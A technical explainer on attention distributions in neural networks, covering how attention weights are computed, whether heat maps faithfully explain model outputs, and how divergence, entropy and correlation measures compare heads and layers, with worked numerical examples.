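# Comparing attention distributions in neural networks, and what the comparison shows about interpretability

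## What an attention distribution is, and what calling it an explanation claims

Attention is an operation in neural networks that combines information from many parts of an input by taking a weighted average. In language models the parts are tokens, the words or word fragments that make up a text. Each available token gets a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one. Together, these weights form an attention distribution. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used attention to improve machine translation, and within a few years it had become the core of most language models.

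The weights are easy to display as a heat map, with each word coloured by its weight. The map seems to show which words the network relied on, and many researchers have read it that way. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) quote Li and colleagues' statement that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models" as the common view, and then dispute it. Researchers have argued about it ever since, and much of the evidence comes from comparing one attention distribution with another, or with some other measure of what mattered.

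### From scores to a weighted average

Every available token has a key vector, which the network matches against requests, and a value vector, which holds the content the token can contribute. The request is also a vector, called the query. In the version that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) made standard, the network takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the entries pairwise, then add) and divides it by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Without this division, scores would tend to grow with dₖ, because the dot product has variance dₖ if the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Very large scores would make the next step hard to train.

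That step is the softmax, which turns scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score sᵢ and divides by the total:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Stack the queries, keys and value vectors as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and the whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Take the text "the film dragged", and suppose that some query has scaled scores of 0, 1 and 2 with the three keys. The exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107, so the weights are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), the output is

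0.090 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.665 × (2, −1) = (1.42, −0.42).

A token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. Raising the score of "film" from 1 to 2 lowers the weight on "dragged" from 0.665 to 0.468, although the score and value vector of "dragged" stay the same. The rest of the network receives only the output, not the weights. If the value vector of "dragged" were (0, 0), the token would still have a weight of 0.665 but would contribute nothing to the output.

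### Where attention sits in a network

Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to a recurrent network, one that reads a sentence word by word and updates a hidden state, a running vector summary, as it goes. Earlier translation networks squeezed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length. The new one kept a hidden state for every source word and, for each word of the translation, took a fresh weighted average of them. Its scores came from a small feedforward network instead of a dot product. Researchers call this additive attention, and in the notation of Jain and Wallace the score of a hidden state h for a query Q is

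score = vᵀ tanh(W₁h + W₂Q),

where training sets v, W₁ and W₂. The hidden states double as keys and value vectors. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights with one row per French word and one column per English word, and the plots looked right: in translating "European Economic Area", the row for "zone" had its weight on "Area", two words further along than a word-by-word reading would put it.

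A recurrent classifier is simpler. It averages the hidden states of a text once and passes the result to a final layer that outputs, say, the probability that a review is positive. So each text has one attention distribution, which makes its heat map tempting as an explanation even though the weights apply to hidden states rather than to individual words. Each hidden state carries information about the whole sentence, especially the words near its position, so a weight of 0.665 at "dragged" is also a weight on information about "the film".

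Transformers, proposed by Vaswani and colleagues, drop the recurrence and use attention throughout. In self-attention, every token has its own query and also provides a key and a value vector for the others. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own learned projections and therefore its own weights. The layer then concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The original model had eight heads per layer, with six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. One head's weights on a text form an attention map, a matrix with one row per query token, and each row is an attention distribution. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. A residual connection also adds each layer's input to its output, so a token's own content reaches the next layer whatever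 the weights are.

Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a possible side benefit, and wrote that individual heads clearly learn different tasks. But the number of attention distributions to interpret grows quickly. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) examines models including GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers of 32 heads. Both are small by present standards, but for a text of 512 tokens, GPT-2 produces 144 attention maps containing 73,728 attention distributions.

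Some recent models also relax the rule that the weights sum to one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head a learned number b and add exp(b) to the denominator of the softmax. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces this change to a 2023 proposal by Miller to add a constant 1. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model that uses the learned term. With b = 1, the weights in the example above shrink to 0.072, 0.197 and 0.534, a total of 0.803. The missing fifth goes to no token, and in GPT-OSS it has no value vector attached, so a head can in effect contribute nothing, as *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that such a term multiplies all of a head's weights by one common factor, so the ranking of the tokens doesn't change. Dividing the weights by 0.803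 recovers the ordinary distribution but discards information about how strongly the head acted.

*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang et al., 2016) describes a network that applies attention at two levels. A recurrent encoder reads the words of each sentence, and a word-level attention layer averages them into a sentence vector. A second encoder reads the sentence vectors, and a sentence-level attention layer averages those into a document vector, from which the classifier predicts a label. The task supplies no question to use as a query, so the query at each level is a fixed vector that the network learns in training. The paper likens the word-level vector to a fixed question about which word is informative.

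Yang and colleagues argued that the weights vary with a word's meaning in context. In one-star Yelp reviews, the weights on "good" cluster near zero. They rise with the rating, while the weights on "bad" fall. This is decent evidence that the weights depend on context, but weaker evidence that the classifier needs them, because a version of the network that gave every word and every sentence equal weight lost only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points of accuracy across the six datasets.

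### What can be compared with what

A researcher who wants to know whether the parts of a network attend to different things can compare several pairs of distributions, some of which are easier to compare than others.

| Comparison | What the two share | What needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads in a layer, same query token | Tokens and input vectors | The heads usually have different value vectors, so equal weights need not give equal outputs |
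| Two layers, same query token | Token positions | By the higher layer, the vector at each position has absorbed content from other tokens |
| Two query tokens, same head | Keys and value vectors | Under a mask the later query has more tokens available |
| Two levels of a hierarchical network | The document | Words and sentences are different items |
| Two training runs of one architecture | The text | Head 3 of one run has no reason to correspond to head 3 of the other |

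Under a causal mask, the tenth token of a text can attend to ten tokens and the five-hundredth to five hundred, so perfectly even attention means weights of 0.1 in one row and 0.002 in the other. Training runs are simpler to compare when the network has a single attention layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, trained eight copies of a recurrent classifier that differed only in their random starting point, to measure how much attention varies by chance.

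In a hierarchical network, word weights sum to one within each sentence, however little that sentence matters to the document. To compare words across sentences, each word's weight must therefore be multiplied by the weight of its sentence. Suppose a document has two sentences with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The three words of the first have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the two words of the second have 0.9 and 0.1. The word with 0.9 has the largest raw weight in the document, but the products are 0.40, 0.24, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.02, which puts that word third. The products sum to one across the document, and only products of this kind are comparable with the weights of a "flat" network, the term *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) uses for a network with a single attention layer over all the words.

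The second encoder mixes neighbouring sentences before the sentence weights apply, so even the product, 0.40, is not exactly the share of the document vector that came from that word. In their published heat maps, Yang and colleagues combined the word weight with the square root of the sentence weight so that high-weight words in low-weight sentences would stay visible. The shades therefore don't represent shares of a single total.

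### What kind of explanation

Suppose a classifier labels a review negative with 0.665 of its attention on "dragged". Someone who offers a heat map of the attention weights as an explanation is claiming that "dragged" mattered most to the output. Serrano and Smith treat heat maps as importance rankings, in which an item with more attention than another is presumed to have mattered more. The ranking can be accurate even if the network mislabels the review, because it concerns what influenced the output, not whether the output was correct.

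Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that such a ranking might have. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They worry about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, will assume that the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning, and may be wrong.

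An explanation can also help people without showing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats utility, whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as separate from the other two qualities. Sun also lists attention weights as one of several ways to score tokens, alongside gradients and deletion.

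The dispute is about faithfulness. If an explanation only had to be plausible, we would test it by asking people, and a second heat map that fit the same prediction would be no objection, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information and will always fail on some inputs. This seems right, so how often and how badly the weights mislead matters more than a single counterexample.

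Explanations also differ in scope. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, call an explanation local if it concerns one output for one input, and global if it describes how the model works in general. They class attention heat maps as local. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Is Attention Explanation?*, also say the debate is mainly about local explanation. But they report work by Clark and colleagues on BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, in which particular attention heads link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners. This finding is about the model in general, so it can be true even if the heat map for any given prediction explains nothing.

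Describing a pattern is also different from showing that it causes something. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about neural networks by the evidence they need, and argues that researchers often report associations in causal language. For example, finding that high weights on "not" accompany negative labels across thousands of reviews establishes only an association. To show that the weights help produce the label, a researcher must change only the weights and see whether the output changes.

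*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a legal model whose designers treat its attention over the sentences of a case as a useful explanation. To support this, they remove the most attended sentences and check whether the predictions change. The check is worth making, but it alters the sentences rather than the attention weights alone. Removing a sentence changes everything the network computes from it, so a changed prediction shows that the sentence mattered but does not isolate the role of the weights.

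Grimsley and colleagues, whose 2020 paper Bibal and colleagues discuss, go further and argue that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, because the link between the attention layer and the output cannot be separated from the model's other components. This is a convincing argument against inferring causes directly from a heat map. It does not rule out experiments that change the weights and hold the other components fixed, as long as researchers report the result as the effect of those weights in that network.

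### The two premises

Jain and Wallace turned the claim of faithfulness into two expectations that a trained network could fail to meet.

- Attention weights should agree with feature importance, meaning scores for how much each input token affects the output, which researchers obtain from gradients or by removing the token.
- Different attention weights should give correspondingly different predictions. If they do not, the alternative weights have as good a claim to be the explanation as the originals.

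Wiegreffe and Pinter call these requirements consistency and exclusivity. In the recurrent classifiers that Jain and Wallace tested, neither held reliably. How much that matters depends on whether one accepts the requirements, and a reader can reject either one without disputing the measurements. Consistency assumes that gradients and removal are a fair standard for judging attention, though Jain and Wallace grant that these measures are not enough to interpret a network. Exclusivity requires that one prediction not have several very different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept consistency but reject exclusivity, because attention offers "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". According to the survey by Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) reject consistency as well, because the established methods agree only slightly with one another.

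The survey also found that most contributors base their arguments on one or two tasks they chose themselves, with different networks around the attention layer, and that how to measure faithfulness remains an open question. Only a few of the works it covers deal with multiple heads. Four years later, Dangal and Shakya still describe the classic studies as largely confined to classifiers. A recurrent classifier produces one attention distribution per text, while even GPT-2 produces tens of thousands, so applying conclusions about the first kind of network to the second requires further argument.

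## Measuring how far apart two attention distributions are

To compare two heads, layers or queries, a researcher needs a rule that turns two lists of weights into one number. Several such rules are in use, and they can rank the same pairs differently. Three made-up distributions over the same five tokens are enough to show how:

A = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05)

B = (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05)

C = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)

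A and B each concentrate on one token, but on different ones. C is uniform.

### Measures that use every weight

The simplest rule is total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance (TVD) is the share of weight that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Turning A into B means moving 0.6 from the first token to the second, so their TVD is 0.60. Turning A into C means moving 0.5 from the first token to the other four, so their TVD is 0.50. If two distributions apply to the same value vectors, their outputs differ by at most the TVD times the largest distance between any two of those vectors. A small TVD therefore guarantees similar outputs, but a large TVD does not guarantee different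 ones.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence works with ratios instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the distributions, so KL(A‖C) is 0.600 but KL(C‖A) is 0.581. This asymmetry suits comparisons with a natural reference point. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), for example, uses KL to compare a head's attention on a protein sequence with its attention on an altered version. The drawback of KL is that it is extremely sensitive to tiny weights. KL(A‖B) is 1.17, but if B's weight on the first token fell from 0.1 to 0.0001, with the difference going to the second token, KL would jump to 5.99 while TVD rose only from 0.60 to 0.70. If the weight reached zero, KL would be infinite.

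Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q), which is never zero where either of them has weight:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is symmetric and runs from 0 to ln 2, about 0.693. It is 0.253 for A and B, and 0.139 for A and C. With base-2 logarithms, as in *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017), the maximum becomes 1 and the value for A and B becomes 0.365, so a JSD value is hard to interpret without knowing the base. Some researchers report the square root of JSD, which, unlike JSD, satisfies the triangle inequality.

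JSD and TVD constrain each other. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) derives the classical bound that JSD is at most ln 2 times TVD, and Pinsker's inequality, which bounds KL from below, implies that JSD is at least half the square of TVD. With a TVD of 0.60, these bounds are 0.416 and 0.18. The lowest JSD that any pair reaches is slightly above the second bound, at about 0.193, for (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Pairs such as (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6) reach the maximum of 0.416 because each distribution puts no weight on the other's top token. B still puts 0.1 on A's top token, and this overlap keeps their JSD below the maximum.

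Researchers don't all use the name "J-S divergence" for the same formula. In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) give a version that averages KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) without forming M. For A and B, it gives 1.17, well above the maximum of the standard Jensen-Shannon divergence. It also adds up the rows of a sentence instead of averaging them, so longer sentences tend to score higher. Their way of judging size is still worth copying. They called a divergence large only if it exceeded the divergence between two versions of the Vicuna language model that shared training data and differed only in minor training details.

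Cosine similarity treats the two lists as vectors and measures the angle between them:

cos(P, Q) = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ / (√Σᵢ pᵢ² · √Σᵢ qᵢ²)

Because attention weights are never negative, cosine similarity runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions. A and B score 0.30, and A and C score 0.62. Cosine similarity uses squares and products of the weights, so large weights dominate and the score barely reflects how a head distributes the remainder. But multiplying all of a head's weights by a common factor doesn't change the score, so it needs no correction in models such as GPT-OSS, where the weights can sum to less than one.

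### Measures that use only the top tokens

Long texts contain thousands of tokens with negligible weight, and some researchers care only about the few with the most. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most attended tokens that two distributions have in common. A and B have different top tokens, so their overlap is 0 at k = 1, but they have the same top three, so it is 1 at k = 3. Overlap with C is undefined at both values of k, because all five of C's tokens tie.

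The choice of k varies widely. *HyLRA* (2026) uses 2,048 tokens in texts of 60,000, while *Token Sparse Attention* (2026) uses the top 1%. An overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random selections of k tokens from n overlap by k/n on average, which is about 3.4% for *HyLRA* and 1% for *Token Sparse Attention*.

Recovered attention mass asks how much of one distribution's weight falls on the tokens that another would select. A's top token holds 0.10 of B's weight and 0.20 of C's. A's top three hold 0.90 and 0.60. Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Kascade*, use a version of this to decide when one layer can reuse another's selection of tokens, which saves computation on long texts. They divide the recovered mass by the most that any k tokens could have recovered:

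sim(P, Q) = (Q's weight on P's top k) / (Q's weight on Q's own top k)

This suits their purpose, but it can give high scores when distributions are diffuse. A's top token receives only a fifth of C's weight, yet it scores the maximum of 1 because no other token receives more.

| Measure | Range | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| KL from the first to the second | 0 to infinity | 1.17 | 0.60 |
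| JSD | 0 to 0.693 | 0.253 | 0.139 |
| Cosine similarity | 0 to 1 (identical) | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 to 1 (identical choice) | 0 | undefined |
| Top-3 overlap | 0 to 1 (identical choice) | 1 | undefined |
| Recovered mass, A's top token | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Recovered mass, A's top three | 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Overlap and recovered mass can also differ widely in real models. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) compares the tokens that a fast selection step picks with the 2,048 that full attention would rank highest. The overlap is only about 0.56 to 0.66, but the selected tokens hold 0.95 to 0.98 of the full attention weight, because a few tokens hold most of the weight and those ranked lower in the top 2,048 add little. Recovered mass is the more relevant measure for approximating a layer's output, but overlap may be more useful for checking whether two heads rank tokens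 alike, although much of it then depends on tokens with almost no influence.

### Diffuse attention and attention elsewhere

C is almost as far from A as B is by TVD, but C differs from A by being more diffuse, while B differs by concentrating on other tokens. Dividing the scores behind A by a larger and larger number before the softmax flattens the distribution towards C without changing the order of the tokens, but no amount of flattening or sharpening turns A into B.

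Entropy separates the two cases. It measures how spread out a single distribution is:

S(P) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy runs from 0, when one token has all the weight, to ln n, when n tokens share it evenly. A and B both have an entropy of 1.010, and C has ln 5, or 1.609. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, about 2.7 for A and B and 5 for C. A researcher should report entropy together with a distance, because A and B have the same entropy and a distance doesn't show what kind of difference separates two distributions.

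This matters more as texts get longer. A head with all its weight on one of 1,000 tokens has a JSD of 0.689 from a uniform distribution over them, almost the maximum of 0.693. Measured from that head, JSD barely distinguishes a uniform head from one that attends to an entirely different token. Diffuse heads are also common enough for this to matter. *ProxyAttn* (2025) found that in a Llama model given texts of 8,000 tokens, heads outside the first layer mostly shared their top tokens and differed mainly in how far down the ranking their weight extended.

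An attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning, causes the opposite problem. Suppose two heads each put 0.8 on the first token of a text and their remaining 0.2 on two different tokens. Their JSD is 0.2 × ln 2, or 0.139, the same to three decimals as for A and C, and their cosine similarity is 0.94. Both have an entropy of 0.500, so the distance does not come from a difference in spread. If the researcher drops the first token and rescales the rest to sum to one, the two heads no longer overlap and the JSD is ln 2. Gao and colleagues dropped the start-of-text token in this way. Doing so reveals differences that the sink hides, but it also treats a head that puts 2% of its weight on ordinary words the same as one that puts all of its weight there.

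Entropies are harder to compare when the number of available tokens differs. Later tokens in a generated text have more tokens to attend to, so many researchers divide entropy by its maximum, ln n, where n is the number of available tokens. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) does this for image models, whose tokens are image patches. But a head that splits its weight evenly between two tokens then scores 0.30 when ten are available and 0.11 when 500 are, even though it is equally focused both times. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) checks its results against other versions of entropy, including raw entropy, entropy over the k largest weights, and entropy over only the first 256 positions. If a finding holds for all of them, the number of available tokens probably doesn't explain it.

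### More than two heads

A layer with 12 heads has 66 pairs, and a researcher can average the JSD over all of them. There is also a version of JSD for any number of distributions. Nielsen (2021), in *Jensen-Shannon divergence and diversity index*, traces it to work by Lin in 1991 and, as a special case of a broader measure, to Sibson in 1969. For H heads with distributions P₁ to P_H and average P̄, it is the mean KL divergence from each head to the average:

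JSD(P₁, …, P_H) = (1/H) Σₕ KL(Pₕ‖P̄)

Splitting each logarithm into two terms gives a more useful form. The first terms add up to minus the mean entropy of the heads. In the second, averaging Pₕ over the heads gives P̄, which leaves the entropy of the average. So, as *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) shows for any set of weights on the distributions,

JSD(P₁, …, P_H) = S(P̄) − (1/H) Σₕ S(Pₕ).

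For A and B the average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), with an entropy of 1.263, and subtracting 1.010 gives the familiar 0.253.

The maximum generalised JSD for H heads is ln H. Each head contributes 1/H of the average, so no token's weight in Pₕ can exceed H times its weight in P̄, and no logarithm in the KL sum can exceed ln H. The JSD reaches this maximum only when no two heads put weight on the same token. If we pick a head uniformly at random and then pick a token according to that head's weights, the generalised JSD is the information the token provides about which head it came from. This is at most ln H, the information needed to identify one of H equally likely heads.

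The maximum grows with the number of heads, so raw values from layers of 8 and 32 heads are not directly comparable. The generalised JSD of A, B and C is 0.252, almost the same as for A and B alone, but as a share of the maximum it drops from 37% to 23%. The mean JSD over the three pairs is 0.177, so a report of "attention diversity" has to state which of these measures it uses.

Reporting the two entropies as well as their difference is better still, because heads that all focus on the same token and heads that are all uniform both have a JSD of 0. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) gives both terms for an image model, each divided by the maximum entropy. Compared with the original DINOv2 model, its version has lower entropy per head but high entropy after averaging across heads. Together, the two values show that each head concentrates on a small region while the heads collectively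 cover much of the picture.

### The order of averaging

A head produces one distribution per query, so comparing two heads over a text requires averaging at some point. The researcher can measure the distance for each query and average the results, or average the attention maps first and measure once, and the two procedures can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose one head puts all its weight on token 4 when the query is token 5, and all its weight on token 3 when the query is token 6. A second head does the reverse. For each query, the two heads attend to different tokens, so the JSD is ln 2. If each head's distributions are first averaged over the two queries, both heads have half their weight on token 3 and half on token 4, so the JSD is 0.

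The bias always runs in this direction because, for TVD, KL and JSD, the distance between two averages is never larger than the average distance. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, warns that averaging attention matrices before computing entropy also systematically overestimates the entropy. In the swapping example, entropy rises from 0 to ln 2. Averaging first therefore makes heads look more diffuse and more alike than they are.

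Several studies avoid this. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) adds up the JSD between two heads token by token. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) computes the JSD for each word and then averages. *EIT* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) does the same with cosine similarity for every pair of heads in a layer.

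Averaging over heads loses information in the same way. If one layer has heads A and B and another has two identical heads with weights (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), the layer averages match exactly, although no head in one layer matches any head in the other. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the heads of a layer before computing entropy, so a high value can come from diffuse heads or from focused heads that attend to different tokens. Gao and colleagues also compare head averages. This is reasonable for studying where a layer's attention goes in total, but the results can't support claims about individual heads. Deshmukh and colleagues first define their similarity score on head averages, but when they applied it, matching each head to the most similar head in the earlier layer worked more reliably than pooling all heads, especially for small k.

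That matching is necessary because head numbers are as arbitrary across layers as they are across training runs. *RealFormer* (2020) points out that reordering the heads of a standard transformer layer, along with their parameters, gives an equivalent network. Wu and colleagues compare each head with its best match in the other layer, but a best match tends to improve as the number of candidates grows, even if the layers are no more alike.

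Even a row-by-row average can hide how much the divergence varies between tokens. A mean JSD of 0.35 could come from heads that differ moderately on every token, or from heads whose attention is identical on half the tokens and doesn't overlap on the rest. *RealFormer* plots the full distribution of token-level values instead of one mean. Deshmukh and colleagues use the worst token in each prompt when choosing which layers should share their selections.

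Merging tokens into words is also a form of averaging. In the data Clark and colleagues used, BERT splits about 8% of words into pieces. To get word-level maps, they sum the attention going to a word's pieces and average the attention coming from them, which keeps every row summing to one. Comparing models that split words differently requires a similar step. But merging never increases TVD, KL or JSD, and it can reduce them drastically. If the first two tokens of the example are pieces of one word, A and B both become (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), and the distance between them falls to zero.

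### Distance back and column

None of the measures so far accounts for token positions. Moving 0.6 of the weight to the next word counts the same as moving it 400 words away. Yet two heads with different maps may share a simple positional pattern, such as attending to the previous token, or may pick out the same tokens from different places in the text.

*SlimKV* (Teng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates these by summarising each attention map in two ways. The lag profile adds up the weights at each distance back, so all weight on the immediately preceding token counts towards distance 1. The column profile adds up the weights each token receives from all queries. The paper then rescales each profile to sum to one and compares profiles by JSD. A head that always attends to the previous token has a lag profile concentrated at 1 and an almost flat column profile. A head that always attends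 to the first token has all its weight in one column and a lag profile spread over every distance.

Two small cases show that the profiles can disagree completely. In both, the queries are tokens 5 and 6, and each head puts all its weight on one token per query.

| Head 1 attends to | Head 2 attends to | JSD row by row | JSD of column profiles | JSD of lag profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 from token 5, 3 from token 6 | 3 from token 5, 4 from token 6 | ln 2 | 0 | ln 2 |
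| 4 from token 5, 4 from token 6 | 3 from token 5, 5 from token 6 | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0 |

The top row repeats the swapping example, in which the heads attend to the same tokens overall but from different distances. In the bottom row, the heads attend over the same distances but to different tokens.

Teng and colleagues used the profiles to measure the effect of removing position information from a language model's keys. For ordinary tokens, the JSD between the profiles before and after removal was 0.0349 for the column profiles and 0.0062 for the lag profiles. The removal therefore changed which tokens received attention more than how far back the model attended. Both values are small partly because the profiles, and the maps they are computed from, are averages, so we can infer little from them about how much individual rows changed.

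Masking also shapes both profiles, because more queries can attend to early tokens and across short distances. In a ten-token text where every query attends evenly to itself and everything before it, the first token receives 29% of all the attention and the last receives 1%. Distances of 0 and 9 also receive 29% and 1%. Two heads can therefore have similar profiles because of masking alone, so the profile produced by even attention is a better baseline than a flat one.

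A single average distance is even cruder. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* reports it alongside entropy, because a head that attends close to the query may focus on one neighbour or spread its weight over dozens. Column profiles can show which tokens a head attends to, but only within one text. Column 7 might be "film" in one text and "of" in the next, so a profile averaged over many texts again reflects only position.

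## What a low or negative correlation between attention distributions means

Correlation is another common way to compare attention distributions, but a low or negative value often does not mean that two heads, layers or levels focus on different things. Two heads can share half their attention weight and have a correlation of zero, or be nearly identical and have a correlation of −1. Focused heads with no token in common usually have a correlation close to zero.

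### Three coefficients

Pearson correlation measures whether two lists rise above and fall below their own means together. If n weights sum to one, their mean is always 1/n, so for two attention distributions P and Q the formula is

r = Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/n)(qᵢ − 1/n) / √(Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/n)² · Σᵢ (qᵢ − 1/n)²)

and multiplying out gives

r = (Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ − 1/n) / √((Σᵢ pᵢ² − 1/n)(Σᵢ qᵢ² − 1/n)).

The Pearson correlation is cosine similarity with 1/n subtracted from each of the three sums in the formula. The subtraction makes negative values possible, but in a long text 1/n is tiny, so the Pearson correlation of two focused heads is almost the same as their cosine similarity. If we draw one token at random according to each head's weights, Σpᵢqᵢ is the probability that both draws land on the same token. The correlation is negative only if that probability is below 1/n.

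Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends on the order of the weights but not their sizes. Kendall's tau is the share of token pairs that the two distributions put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The tau-b version adjusts for ties.

These coefficients can even differ in sign. For A = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05) and B = (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05), the distributions from the previous section, Pearson correlation is −0.14, rho is 0.75 and tau-b is 0.63. Pearson correlation is negative because each head gives its one large weight to a token that the other head gives a small weight. The rank coefficients are positive because both heads rank the first three tokens above the last two, which puts six of the ten pairs of tokens in the same order.

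The correlation also depends on how it is computed. Wu and colleagues computed a Pearson correlation for each word's attention distribution and then averaged over words. Teng and colleagues instead averaged the attention maps, flattened each into a list without the masked entries, and correlated the lists. Flattening adds some agreement that comes from the mask alone. If two heads both spread their weight evenly over the unmasked tokens, their correlation is undefined in every row, but their flattened maps have a correlation of 1, because both have a weight of 1 in the first row and weights of 0.1 in the tenth. Coarser maps also correlate better. When Teng and colleagues removed position information from the keys of ordinary tokens, the correlation with the original map was 0.757 entry by entry and 0.892 after they averaged the entries within blocks.

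### Worked cases

The distributions in this table are made up, and the values are calculated from the formulas, not measured in a trained model.

| Two distributions | Pearson correlation | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Even over separate halves of a text | −1 | 0.693 |
| All weight on one token each, different tokens, 100 available | −0.01 | 0.693 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.347 |
| Ten weights alternating between 0.11 and 0.09, and the reverse | −1 | 0.005 |
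| 0.8 on the same token, 0.2 on different tokens, ten available | 0.93 | 0.139 |
| The same pair without the shared token, rescaled to sum to one | −0.125 | 0.693 |

The top two rows belong to one family. If two heads each spread their weight evenly over k of n tokens, with no token in common, then

r = −k / (n − k).

The correlation is −1 when k is half of n, −0.11 when k is 10 and n is 100, and −0.01 when k is 1 and n is 100. The heads share no tokens in any of these cases, so their JSD is always ln 2, but the correlation moves toward 0 as they focus on fewer tokens. Two focused heads in a long text cannot have a strongly negative correlation. If each puts at least half its weight on a single token out of 1,000, the correlation can't fall below −0.004, whichever tokens those are. A researcher who requires a correlation near −1 before concluding that heads focus on different tokens will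 therefore miss the clearest examples.

In the third row, the heads share half their weight, and if we draw one token at random from each head's distribution, the two tokens match a quarter of the time. With four tokens, they would also match a quarter of the time if one of the heads were uniform, so the correlation is zero. Adding 96 tokens that neither head attends to raises the correlation to 0.49, although both heads' weights on the original four tokens stay the same.

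The fourth row is the most misleading. Both heads are almost uniform, and moving only 10% of the weight would turn one into the other. But Pearson correlation divides by the size of the deviations from the mean, so deviations of 0.01 in one pair of heads can affect the result as much as deviations of 0.4 in another. If a head is exactly uniform, its deviations are all zero, and the correlation is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Dropping such pairs from an average leaves out the most diffuse heads, so a paper should state how many it dropped.

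### Attention sinks

In the last two rows of the table, two heads put four fifths of their weight on the same token, an attention sink, and the rest on entirely different tokens from each other. Their correlation is 0.93 if the researcher includes the sink and −0.125 if the researcher leaves it out.

The case is realistic. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in 70B and 78% in 405B. Any two distributions that each put at least 0.8 on the first of 100 or more tokens have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.94, however the remaining weight is spread. In the 405B model, about 61% of head pairs consist of two such heads, so a table of correlations between heads would mostly reflect the sink.

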